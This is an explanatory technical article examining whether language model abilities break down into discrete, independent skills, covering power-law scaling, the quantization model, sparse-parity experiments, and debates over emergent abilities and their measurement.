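# Whether language model capabilities decompose into discrete independent skills

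## Skills, loss curves and the assumptions of additive models

A language model predicts the next token in a text, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions over a very large body of text. When they add parameters, text and training time, the average quality of the predictions improves along a smooth curve. Individual abilities often improve less smoothly, and models may fail at a task across a wide range of sizes but succeed at a somewhat larger size.

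Additive skill models are meant to explain both observations. They treat a language model's ability as a long list of separate skills, where a skill is a reusable ability that improves predictions on some set of inputs. The model's total error is then a sum over the list, with each skill weighted by the share of predictions that rely on it. If such a list exists, researchers might be able to predict which abilities a larger model will gain and to understand a model one skill at a time.

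### Loss and power laws

Loss is the standard measure of prediction error. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to that word. The loss on a test text is the average of the losses on all its tokens. For example, a model that assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three correct tokens has losses of 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average 0.77. This average is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

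Real text does not allow a loss of zero. Many words can follow "I really like", and no model can always pick the right one. Researchers therefore split the loss into a floor E, which remains however large the model grows, and the reducible loss above it. For a model with N parameters the usual formula is

L(N) = E + A · N^(−α_N)

where A is a constant and α_N is the scaling exponent for parameters. The second term is a power law: doubling N shrinks the reducible loss by the same proportion whether the model was small or large to begin with. Suppose the floor is 1.7, a small model has a reducible loss of 0.8, and every tenfold increase in parameters halves it. Over three such increases the total loss runs 2.5, 2.1, 1.9, 1.8, and the exponent is about 0.3.

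Measured exponents for language are much smaller. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) found an exponent of about 0.083 for six models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI released in a range of sizes. A power law with that exponent falls by about 17 percent for each tenfold increase in parameters, and halving it takes some 4,200 times as many parameters. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) fits the formula with a floor to eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the fit accounts for 99.94 percent of the variation in their losses. A close fit is easier to get with three adjustable numbers and only eight models, but a large jump in loss at any one size would have prevented it.

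### Abilities that appear abruptly

Emergence means a sharp rise in performance on one task over a narrow range of scale or training time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and translation from a few examples among the reported cases. Whether these rises are really sudden is disputed. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring rule can make steady improvement look like a jump. For example, if a test gives credit only when all five tokens of an answer are right, a model that gets each token right half the time scores about 3 percent, and a model that gets each right 90 percent of the time scores about 59 percent.

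Some jumps still appear under a finer measure, though. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability that Pythia models gave to the correct next token, with ten training runs at each of five model sizes. In the run they plot for a task of continuing a repeated sequence, the probability stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model. The timing varied at random from run to run. Larger models acquired the ability earlier on average, and some of the small ones never did. Each test used a single prompt, so the result concerns particular predictions and leaves open whether a broad ability such as multi-step reasoning appears in the same way.

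The newest models also show the contrast between average loss and individual abilities. OpenAI first published loss figures for its own models in November 2026, in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) that the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the latest models. Over the same period, the models went from fluent conversation to expert-level cybersecurity and results on open mathematical problems.

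Two cautions apply to these numbers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. This acceleration does not contradict a smooth scaling law, which relates loss to resources, not to dates. Raschka remarks that he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Kaplan (2026) cautions in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. That stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things, so part of what OpenAI's newest models can do comes from training that the loss does not measure.

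### Many small jumps under one smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues proposed the best-known additive account. They call the basic skills quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete chunks. A quantum may be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill, and a language model either has it or lacks it. Larger models have more quanta, and well-trained models acquire the most useful ones first.

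Suppose that 50 percent of predictions rely on skill A, 25 percent on B, 15 percent on C and 10 percent on D, and that the loss on a prediction is 1 if the model lacks the skill and 0 if it has it. As the model learns A, B, C and D in turn, its average loss falls from 1.00 to 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 and 0. A test of skill D alone would show no progress until the last step, and then complete success. With many thousands of skills, most of them rare, each step in the average is too small to see. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the loss this way, as the sum of the use frequencies of the skills that the model has not learned. If use frequency falls with rank as a power law, so that the k-th most used skill has frequency p_k proportional to k^−(α+1), the reducible loss also follows a power law.

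*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adapts the idea to argue that architectures able to express more kinds of computation should scale better, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to motivate a joint law for model size and the amount of unique text. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could predict a future capability by estimating how often the skill would help predict the training text. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on the OpenAI chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

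### A toy problem with known skills

Nobody knows what the skills are in ordinary text, so Michaud and colleagues built a problem called multitask sparse parity, in which the skills are known. Each input consists of control bits, exactly one of which is 1, and random task bits. The control bit that is 1 identifies the subtask. Each subtask has its own hidden subset of task-bit positions, and the network must output the parity of the bits at those positions, which is 0 if their sum is even and 1 if it is odd.

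Take three control bits and six task bits, and let the hidden subset be positions 1, 4 and 5 for subtask 1 and positions 1, 3 and 6 for subtask 2. The input

010 101101

has its second control bit on, so subtask 2 applies. The task bits at positions 1, 3 and 6 are 1, 1 and 1, their sum is 3, and the answer is 1. Change the control bits to 100 and leave the rest alone: now positions 1, 4 and 5 count, they hold 1, 1 and 0, and the answer is 0. The network never sees the subsets. It gets inputs and answers and has to find out for itself which positions matter.

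The main experiment had 500 subtasks, each with three relevant bits out of 100, and α was 0.4, which makes the most common subtask about 25 times as frequent as the tenth and 630 times as frequent as the hundredth. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On each subtask the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the mean loss fell smoothly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 64 two-bit subtasks, in which the fall in the weighted average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall on the median subtask.

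Many abrupt steps can therefore add up to a smooth loss curve in a trained network. Whether a language model's smooth loss curve arises the same way depends on how closely text resembles the toy problem.

### Five assumptions

The additive picture in its simplest form combines five assumptions about skills. Each has everyday cases that fit it.

1. A model learns a skill all at once. A caller who remembers nine digits of a ten-digit phone number still cannot get through.
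2. Each prediction depends on one skill. A quiz contestant who has to name the capital of Peru needs that fact and no other.
3. No skill needs another first. Someone can learn the Italian word for bread before or after learning how a knight moves in chess.
4. Learning one skill neither helps nor hinders another. Swimming lessons leave a child's spelling as it was.
5. The list of skills is fixed and the same for all models. Every candidate in a driving test faces the same set of manoeuvres.

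Exceptions are just as easy to find. People get better at drawing gradually. Giving a wedding speech takes several abilities at once, and a pupil who cannot subtract cannot do long division. A tennis player who takes up squash may improve their footwork but lose some of their tennis swing. Two people who both add 48 and 27 correctly may use different methods, one carrying digits and the other rounding 48 up to 50.

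Multitask sparse parity meets most of these assumptions by construction. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits can do no better than guess, because the third is as likely to be 0 as 1. The control bits assign every input to a single subtask. The experimenters wrote the list of subtasks and designed none as a step towards another. The design leaves open only the assumption about helping and hindering, because the subtasks all share one hidden layer. Michaud and colleagues therefore present the experiment as a proof of concept for data with the right structure.

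### Discrete does not mean independent

Discreteness and independence are separate assumptions, and one can fail while the other holds. A skill is discrete if a model acquires it in a single step. Skills are independent if none of them requires, helps or hinders another. The two properties are easy to confuse because the original model has both, but later theories have kept one and dropped the other.

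Minniti and colleagues still describe discrete quanta that a network learns suddenly, but the network cannot learn some quanta before others, and learning one can make the next easier to learn. In one of their experiments, each of 32 tasks combines its own parity with a parity that several tasks share. The loss on the task they single out drops to an intermediate level when the network learns one parity, stays there, and drops again when the network learns the other.

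By contrast, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, represent each skill in the parity problem as a function that is zero on every other skill's inputs, so no skill affects another in their equations. But each skill grows gradually along an S-shaped curve, and at half strength its squared-error loss has already fallen to a quarter of its starting value. Both theories can still produce a power law in the total loss, though Minniti and colleagues' theory requires an extra condition on how the number of skills grows as their frequency falls. A smooth power law is therefore weak evidence for either independence or discreteness.

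Loss on a single token is also hard to interpret. Michaud and colleagues borrow terms from genetics, calling a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. When they tracked individual tokens across the Pythia models, loss on some fell in one sharp drop, but loss on most fell at several scales. They read the gradual cases as polygenic, but the curves alone cannot rule out gradual learning without discrete skills. They also concede that some of the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one run per model size.

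Michaud and colleagues call the claim that everything a model learns is discrete underneath "probably our riskiest assumption", and say it might be simpler to treat scaling as a smooth process than to suppose that most tasks depend on many hidden quanta. They also modelled the quanta as independent and learned in an order set only by how often each is used, but suggest that a hierarchical dependency graph, in which some skills rest on others, could make more sense. Three years later, *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) still describes the dependencies between skills as largely unexplored in this framework. Michaud and colleagues also allow that scaling might completely change what a network learns, in which case a large model would not simply have a small model's skills plus some new ones. They do not list interference between skills as a limitation, although their parity networks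 had to learn up to 500 subtasks with a single layer of at most 500 neurons.

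## How independent skills add up to a smooth scaling law

### Learning by memory alone

Two years before Michaud and colleagues proposed quanta, Hutter (2021) calculated in *Learning Curve Theory* how fast a program would improve if it could only memorize. In this toy model, each example has one feature, such as a word, that determines the correct label. The program stores every example. When a feature comes up again, the program repeats the stored label, and when a feature is new, it makes an error. The program therefore learns each feature the first time that feature appears, and learning one feature never affects its accuracy on another.

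Let p_k be the probability that an example has feature k. After D examples, the program still lacks feature k with probability (1 − p_k)^D, and it needs that feature on the next example with probability p_k. The expected error adds up the products:

error(D) = sum over k of p_k · (1 − p_k)^D

After 1,000 examples, the program has almost certainly encountered a feature that appears once in 100 examples. It has a 37 percent chance of having missed one that appears once in 1,000, and a 90 percent chance of having missed one that appears once in 10,000. After D examples, the remaining error comes mostly from features with a frequency of about 1/D or less. If the frequency p_k of the kth most common feature is proportional to k^−(α+1), the rank at which the frequency drops to 1/D grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the error falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

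The power law requires the features to have uneven frequencies. With 1,000 equally common features, the error after D examples is about e^(−D/1,000), which is 37 percent after 1,000 examples and 0.005 percent after 10,000. This exponential fall is much steeper than any power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) derives both the exponential and the power-law curves, and identifies Hutter's theory and the quantization model with the power-law curve.

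Hutter describes the model as "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model" and does not know whether the formula α/(α+1) holds outside it. The model also has nothing that corresponds to network size, because the program's memory is unlimited.

### The quantization model line by line

Michaud and colleagues replace features with skills and add a limit on model size. Their derivation starts with a single prediction that relies on skill k. Its loss is E + Δ until the model learns the skill, and E afterward. This assumes that learning is all-or-nothing and that the floor E and the gain Δ are the same for every skill.

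The next line averages over all predictions. If a share p_k of them relies on skill k, then

L = E + Δ · (sum of p_k over the skills that the model lacks)

This assumes that each prediction relies on one skill. If a prediction needed two, its loss would depend on the pair, and the separate shares would no longer add up to the total. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) explicitly assumes that the losses add up. It writes the reducible loss as a sum of p_k · q_k, where p_k is the weight of pattern k and q_k is the loss that remains on it. The losses can be added this way even if learning is not all-or-nothing, because q_k can take intermediate values.

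Now suppose that the model has learned exactly the n most used skills, so the sum starts at skill n+1. This assumes that the model learns skills strictly from most to least used, that a missing prerequisite never delays a skill, and that learning one skill doesn't prevent the model from learning another.

The fourth line assumes that the frequencies in the data follow p_k = k^−(α+1)/Z, where Z is a constant that makes them add up to 1. *Olmo Hybrid* supports this assumption by comparing skills to words, and Hutter found that the frequencies of words in a sample book are roughly inversely proportional to their rank. But there is no agreed way to count skills, unlike words, which are easy to count.

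Finally, an integral replaces the sum. The integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity is n^−α/α, so

L(n) − E ≈ Δ/(αZ) · n^−α

Summing to infinity assumes that there are infinitely many skills. For α = 0.4, Z is about 3.1, and the model lacks the skill needed for 31 percent of predictions after learning ten skills, 13 percent after a hundred and 5 percent after a thousand. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.4.

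The assumption of equal gains matters less than the others. Michaud and colleagues consider a case where rarer skills bring larger gains, with Δ equal to −log p_k. This adds a term proportional to n^−α · log n to the loss, which bends the curve slightly but leaves it close to a power law. A stronger dependence would change the exponent. For instance, if the gain fell with rank as k^−γ, the loss would fall as n^−(α+γ), because frequency and gain affect the loss only through their product.

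### From skills to parameters, data and steps

So far the loss depends on n, the number of skills learned, which a developer cannot set directly. Each resource needs a separate assumption to connect it to n.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, c. A model with N parameters then has room for N/c skills, and its reducible loss is proportional to N^−α. The assumption also means that two skills cannot save space by sharing parameters.

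To explain how loss falls with more data, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a model learns a skill once the training set contains τ examples of it. A set of D examples contains about D · p_k examples of skill k, so the last skill learned, skill n, satisfies D · p_n = τ. Because p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), n grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). The threshold must be the same for all skills, and examples of one skill must not help the model learn another. Hutter's program needs only one example of each skill (τ = 1). A higher threshold leaves the exponent unchanged but makes the result depend less on which rare examples happen to be in the training set.

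For training steps, we assume that the time to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k. If the most used skill takes T_1 steps, the n-th most used takes T_1 · n^(α+1). After T steps the model has learned about (T/T_1)^(1/(α+1)) skills, which again gives the exponent α/(α+1).

These formulas apply when one resource is scarce and the others are plentiful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* treats the case where parameters and text are both scarce, by letting them jointly determine n. With U unique tokens, the formula is

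L(N, U) = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(α+1)))^α

In this formula, extra text helps a large model more than a small one, because the small one has no room for the skills that the text would teach. The widely used Chinchilla formula has a separate term for each resource, so the benefit of extra text is the same at every model size. Across 20 combinations of model size and amount of text, the skill-based formula had a typical error of 0.013 in the loss, against 0.027 for the Chinchilla formula, despite having one fewer adjustable number. Also fitting how sharply one limit gives way to the other reduced the error to 0.008. These results are good evidence that parameters and data limit the same quantity, but much weaker evidence that this quantity is a number of skills, since any quantity that depended on N and U in the same way would produce the same formula.

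### Skills as functions that never overlap

Michaud and colleagues assumed that learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, and Nam and colleagues derived it from equations for multitask sparse parity. Their function for skill k, g_k, equals the correct answer, written as +1 or −1, on inputs from subtask k and is 0 on all others. The correct answer to any input is then the sum of all the g_k, and their model is

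f = a_1 b_1 g_1 + a_2 b_2 g_2 + … + a_N b_N g_N

Training adjusts the numbers a_k and b_k, and the model has the functions g_k from the start. The product a_k b_k is the strength of skill k, which has to grow from nearly 0 to 1.

The equations decouple at the point where one squares the error. On an input x, the error is

(1 − a_1 b_1) g_1(x) + (1 − a_2 b_2) g_2(x) + …

Its square contains one squared term per skill and a cross term for each pair of skills, such as 2(1 − a_1 b_1)(1 − a_2 b_2) g_1(x) g_2(x). On every input, at least one of g_1(x) and g_2(x) is 0, so this cross term is 0, and so are all the others. With plentiful data, the average loss is

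L = ½ · (sum over k of p_k (1 − a_k b_k)²) + a constant for the skills that the model has no function for

The slope of this loss with respect to a_1 contains only a_1, b_1 and p_1. Progress on skill 2 therefore cannot speed up or slow down skill 1. If g_1 and g_2 were both nonzero on some inputs, the cross term could survive there, and each skill's progress would depend on the other's. (With unlimited data, overlapping functions would still decouple if they were uncorrelated, because their cross terms would average to zero.)

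Decoupling also requires each skill to have its own parameters, a_k and b_k. Sparse parity data ensure only that the functions do not overlap. In an ordinary network all the subtasks use the same hidden layer, so the network could fail to match these equations even on data that fit them perfectly.

If a_k and b_k start out equal and training proceeds in very small steps, the strength R_k = a_k b_k changes at the rate

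dR_k/dt = 2η p_k R_k (1 − R_k)

where η is the learning rate. The solution is an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R_k(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/R_k(0) − 1) · e^(−2η p_k t))

Growth is slow at first because a_k and b_k are both small and each grows in proportion to the other. It speeds up as they grow, and slows again when little error remains. Time appears in the formula only as p_k · t, so a skill half as common follows the same curve at half the speed. With α = 0.4, if the most common skill reaches half strength after 1,000 steps, the second most common takes about 2,600 and the tenth about 25,000.

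The steps exponent α/(α+1) therefore does not depend on all-or-nothing learning. In this model, many skills can be partly learned at once. If every skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength, for example, nine rarer skills have passed 5 percent by the time the tenth most common skill reaches 95 percent. As training continues, the same pattern of finished, half-finished and barely started skills shifts towards rarer skills, and the loss keeps falling as the same power of the number of steps.

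The exponents for data and model size also match. For data, one example is enough to learn a skill if training lasts long enough, because the functions g_k are present from the start, and the expected loss is Hutter's sum multiplied by a constant. For model size, Nam and colleagues assume that a model with N functions learns the N most common skills, which gives the exponent α. For training steps, the equation implies that more common skills are learned first.

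### The best use of compute

Nam and colleagues add an exponent for compute, which they define as C = N × T, the number of skill functions times the number of training steps. Up to constants, the reducible loss is roughly T^(−α/(α+1)) + N^(−α). Compute is wasted if training stops well before the model has learned all the skills it has room for, or continues long after. The most efficient choice is to train just long enough to learn the rarest skill that fits, which makes T proportional to N^(α+1). Compute then grows as N^(α+2), and the loss falls as C^(−α/(α+2)).

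For α = 0.4 the predictions are:

| Limiting resource | Exponent | Value at α = 0.4 | Increase that halves the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | 0.4 | 5.7 times |
| Training examples | α/(α+1) | 0.286 | 11.3 times |
| Training steps | α/(α+1) | 0.286 | 11.3 times |
| Compute | α/(α+2) | 0.167 | 64 times |

The figure for compute is the product of 5.7 and 11.3, since halving the loss takes both a larger model and a longer run.

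When α is as small as 0.1, about a third of all use in an infinite list falls on skills beyond the 50,000th. Nam and colleagues simulated their model with 50,000 skills at that α. The loss fell faster than the power law, and they had to correct the formula for the finite list to match it. An additive account of a language model with a similarly small exponent would need a very long list of skills for the loss to follow a power law.

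### Five hundred subtasks

Michaud and colleagues tested these predictions in their 500-subtask experiment, where α was 0.4, by varying the width of the network, the training time and the size of the training set (from 10,000 to 5 million examples). The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the mean loss followed an approximate power law in each resource.

The predicted exponents were less accurate. For training steps, the theory gives 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. The networks learned rare subtasks sooner than expected, in a time proportional to p_k^−0.81, so a subtask 100 times as rare took about 42 times as long. Using this relationship in the derivation raises the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. The finite list of subtasks may explain some of the remaining gap. The loss reaches zero once a network has learned all 500 subtasks, and after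 the first ten it already falls as about n^−0.5, compared with n^−0.4 for an infinite list.

In runs with other values of α, the exponent for parameters was lower than α when α was small and higher when α was large. The exponent for data was well above the prediction when α was small. Michaud and colleagues suspect this happened because they recorded each network at its lowest average test loss, before it had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they counted those subtasks as well, the number learned grew roughly as D^(1/(α+1)), so the central step of the data derivation matched the experiments better than the loss curve derived from it.

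### Five skills predicted from one

Nam and colleagues tried to predict when individual skills would appear. Their equations assume the parity functions are already known, but a real network has to learn them, so the researchers first measured the difference this makes in a network trained on a single subtask. The network learned about 22 times more slowly than in the equations. It needed about 800 examples of the skill and about four hidden neurons to represent it.

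They then trained networks on five subtasks together, with α = 0.6 and three relevant bits out of 32 for each subtask. With only the numbers from the single subtask, the equations predicted roughly when each of the five skills would appear as training time, data or network width increased. They also trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on five subtasks with α = 0.9. The time for skill k to reach 5 percent strength grew as k^(α+1), as predicted.

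If the skills strongly affected one another, measurements of a single skill would poorly predict results for five, so the result is evidence that skills are nearly independent in these networks. But the test was lenient. The standard network had 1,000 hidden neurons, and the five subtasks needed only about 20 of them, at four per skill, so competition for neurons was unlikely.

The networks also departed from the equations in three ways. First, skills appeared at about the predicted time but took longer to reach full strength. The theory treats each parity function as a single skill, but a network builds it from several neurons, and each neuron's contribution follows its own roughly S-shaped curve. The slower neurons make the combined curve take longer to level off. Nam and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three neurons, where two contributions level off at about the same time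 and the third arrives later.

Real networks also departed from the equations on skills with few examples. In the equations, 400 of the required 800 examples bring a skill to 29 percent of full strength, and even a handful helps a little. Real networks gained less from the first few examples and then improved more abruptly. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network treats a few examples of a rare skill as noise in the data for common ones. If they are right, the number of examples a skill needs depends on what else is in the training set, and learning looks more like an all-or-nothing step because the skills are not independent.

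The third difference appeared in small networks. Results varied widely between runs, and in a few runs the network used its neurons to learn a rarer skill instead of a more common one. Random starting values may be the cause. With five skills and α = 0.6, learning the third most common skill removes about 10 percent of the initial loss, while learning the second would have removed 20 percent. Michaud and colleagues also found that their results for network size were noisier than those for data, and they too suspected the starting values. Such occasional exceptions need not change the exponent, as long as networks still learn more common skills first on average.

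### From parity problems to language

All these experiments used data built from separate subtasks, with frequencies set to follow a power law. Given such data, the curve is mathematically bound to be smooth if a network learns the common subtasks before the rare ones. The networks learned in approximately that order, although nothing in the training procedure required them to keep the subtasks separate, so the mechanism is possible in a real network.

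A smooth scaling curve does not establish that language models have separate skills, because a power law can have other causes. Hutter describes one that involves no skills. One can approximate a continuous function of d variables by dividing its domain into a grid of small cells and storing one value for each cell. If the function does not change too steeply, the error with m stored values falls as m^(−1/d). With 12 variables the exponent is 0.083, the same value that Michaud and colleagues measured for the Pythia models. The match is a coincidence of a crude model, but it shows that a single exponent is weak evidence of its cause.

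The learning curve also depends on how the data are structured. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with the Random Hierarchy Model, an artificial problem in which layers of hidden rules generate each input, much as a grammar builds sentences from phrases and phrases from words. The learning curve for that problem is S-shaped, and the number of examples needed to reach the steep part grows exponentially with the number of layers. Text has both this kind of layered structure and many separate facts, while the parity experiments contain only separate tasks.

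Nam and colleagues say that their model can represent any weighted sum of skills but not complex interactions among them. Michaud and colleagues note that a network is usually either guessing or nearly perfect on a parity subtask, so its losses on individual inputs fall into two groups, whereas the Pythia models' losses on individual tokens don't separate this way.

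## Whether a skill is learned all at once or by degrees

The assumption that a model learns each skill all at once may hold for parity problems but not for text. Testing the assumption requires first deciding which measurement should jump if it is true.

A claim that a skill was learned all at once could refer to a model's benchmark score, such as the share of sums it gets exactly right, to its loss on those sums, or to the computation it uses to do them. A jump in one does not imply a jump in the others. If a model's probability for the correct one of two options rises from 45 to 55 percent, its answer changes from wrong to right, while its loss falls only from 0.80 to 0.60. A network may also build up a method over thousands of training steps but gain nothing from it until the last part works, so that the loss drops suddenly even though the computation changed gradually.

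### Jumps in the score

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the best-known case against emergence in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They assume that loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. A model with loss ℓ on a token gives the correct token a probability of e^−ℓ. If errors on different tokens are independent, it gets m tokens in a row right with a probability of about e^−mℓ. Suppose each tenfold increase in size halves the loss per token, from 1.6 to 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Accuracy on five-token answers then rises from 0.03 percent to 2, 14, 37 and 61 percent, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 4.0 to 2.8, 1.6, 0.9 and 0.5. The smallest model would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability.

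"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When the same outputs were scored by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was better than chance.

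"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examines abilities that other researchers had marked as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92 percent of these cases appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only if the correct option has the highest probability. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities.

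This is good evidence that many reported jumps were only in the score. It cannot show whether the loss on a particular skill is smooth, because the argument assumes a smooth loss. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks that still show discontinuities under continuous measures, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticizes the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the range of the scores by the typical step from one model size to the next. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get an emergence score of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent even though the last step is plainly a jump.

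Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested saved copies of them on 12 benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which consist of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss had fallen to about 2.2. Performance then improved gradually rather than jumping. On the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues found the same turning point when they measured the probability of the correct option.

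The Brier score, however, fell even before the turning point. Du and colleagues warn that such a fall need not mean progress. For example, on a question with four options, a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75, while a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, though neither is more accurate than chance. The Brier score can therefore improve smoothly because a model becomes less overconfident, which may also have happened with LaMDA.

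Averaging over questions may also hide a good deal of change in the flat part of an emergence curve. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the questions in each of six benchmarks by difficulty and scores the answers with a variant of the Brier score. As models grow, performance on the hardest questions first gets worse and then improves, while performance on the easiest first improves, then dips, then climbs steadily. These opposite trends can cancel, keeping the average flat until both groups improve together.

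More recent work has done little to settle the disagreement. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) compares the log-probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence during training. For most grammatical rules, the margin between the two grows as accuracy rises, and different rules improve at different times while the training loss changes smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported jumps, and leaves open which of the others reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

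### Loss on single tokens

The additive model predicts loss, so losses on single tokens test it more directly than benchmark scores do. Michaud and colleagues ran seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. Losses close to zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. But these tokens add almost nothing to the average loss. Most of it comes from tokens with a loss of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability between about 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,000.

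If every skill cut the loss from the same high value to the same low one, the losses would form two clusters. They do not, which is evidence against the simplest version of the quantization model, where every skill has the same floor E and the same gain Δ. Skills could still be discrete if their floors and gains differ, because those differences would blur the two clusters together. For example, a model that knows some geography can be almost certain of the word after "The capital of France is", but the word after "I really like" stays uncertain whatever the model knows.

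The curves for single tokens are harder to reconcile with all-or-nothing learning, because the loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret these tokens as polygenic, meaning that several quanta each reduce the loss. To predict the last word of "The Danube flows into the Black", a model might use one quantum to expect a noun, another to expect a body of water, and a third to recall the fact itself. If these quanta cut the loss by 3, 2 and 2.5 bits and models acquire them at different sizes, the loss falls in three steps.

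The same reasoning applies to whole benchmarks. Performance on a benchmark improves gradually if the quanta it requires are far apart in the order of learning, and suddenly if it requires only one quantum or several that are close together in that order.

With enough small drops, the polygenic reading can match any falling curve as closely as one likes. For example, six drops, one between each pair of neighbouring sizes, exactly reproduce any falling curve measured at seven model sizes. No falling curve can therefore count against the reading unless something other than the curve fixes the number, size or timing of the drops.

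The hypothesis becomes testable once it specifies which tokens rely on the same quantum. Two such tokens should improve at the same point in training, and they should still improve together in a second run where that point comes earlier or later. Disabling the part of the network that implements the quantum should worsen predictions of both tokens but not of unrelated ones. If a model either has a skill or lacks it, repeated runs at one model size should also split into a group with the skill and a group without it, with few models in between.

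Michaud and colleagues called for repeated runs too, but proposed checking whether the mean loss across runs falls smoothly. The mean can mislead because, if the chance of learning a skill rises gradually with model size, the mean loss falls gradually even if no single model has only partly learned the skill.

### The same training with different seeds

The random seed of a training run determines, among other things, the network's starting parameters and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. The share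 of successful runs rose more gradually, except at the bottom of the range, where successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, at three layers. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could have seen a jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on the seed.

Schaeffer and colleagues warned about scores like exact match on a 40-digit sum. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the highest loss on any token of each answer, which is continuous, and still found two clusters. This measure is strict, though, because one badly predicted digit can give an otherwise good answer a poor score.

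Their experiment on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, avoids this problem. They took a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU in the mix, most copies scored close to zero. With 10 percent, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20 percent, every copy scored around the guessing level or above it. In the 10 percent mix, the ordinary loss on the answers also split, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001), while the training loss formed one smooth cluster across the 80 copies. But the copies near zero had failed to answer in the required format, so the all-or-nothing skill was using that format.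 Models may well acquire the knowledge behind the answers by degrees.

A third experiment tested whether networks learned that English speakers turn a statement into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The training examples also fit a cruder rule based on word order. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks at each size. Those with three layers learned the grammatical rule only partially, clustering around 70 percent accuracy on sentences that separate the two rules. Most of those with six layers scored 100 percent, and some scored 0. Whether learning is all-or-nothing therefore seems to depend on the network as well as on the skill.

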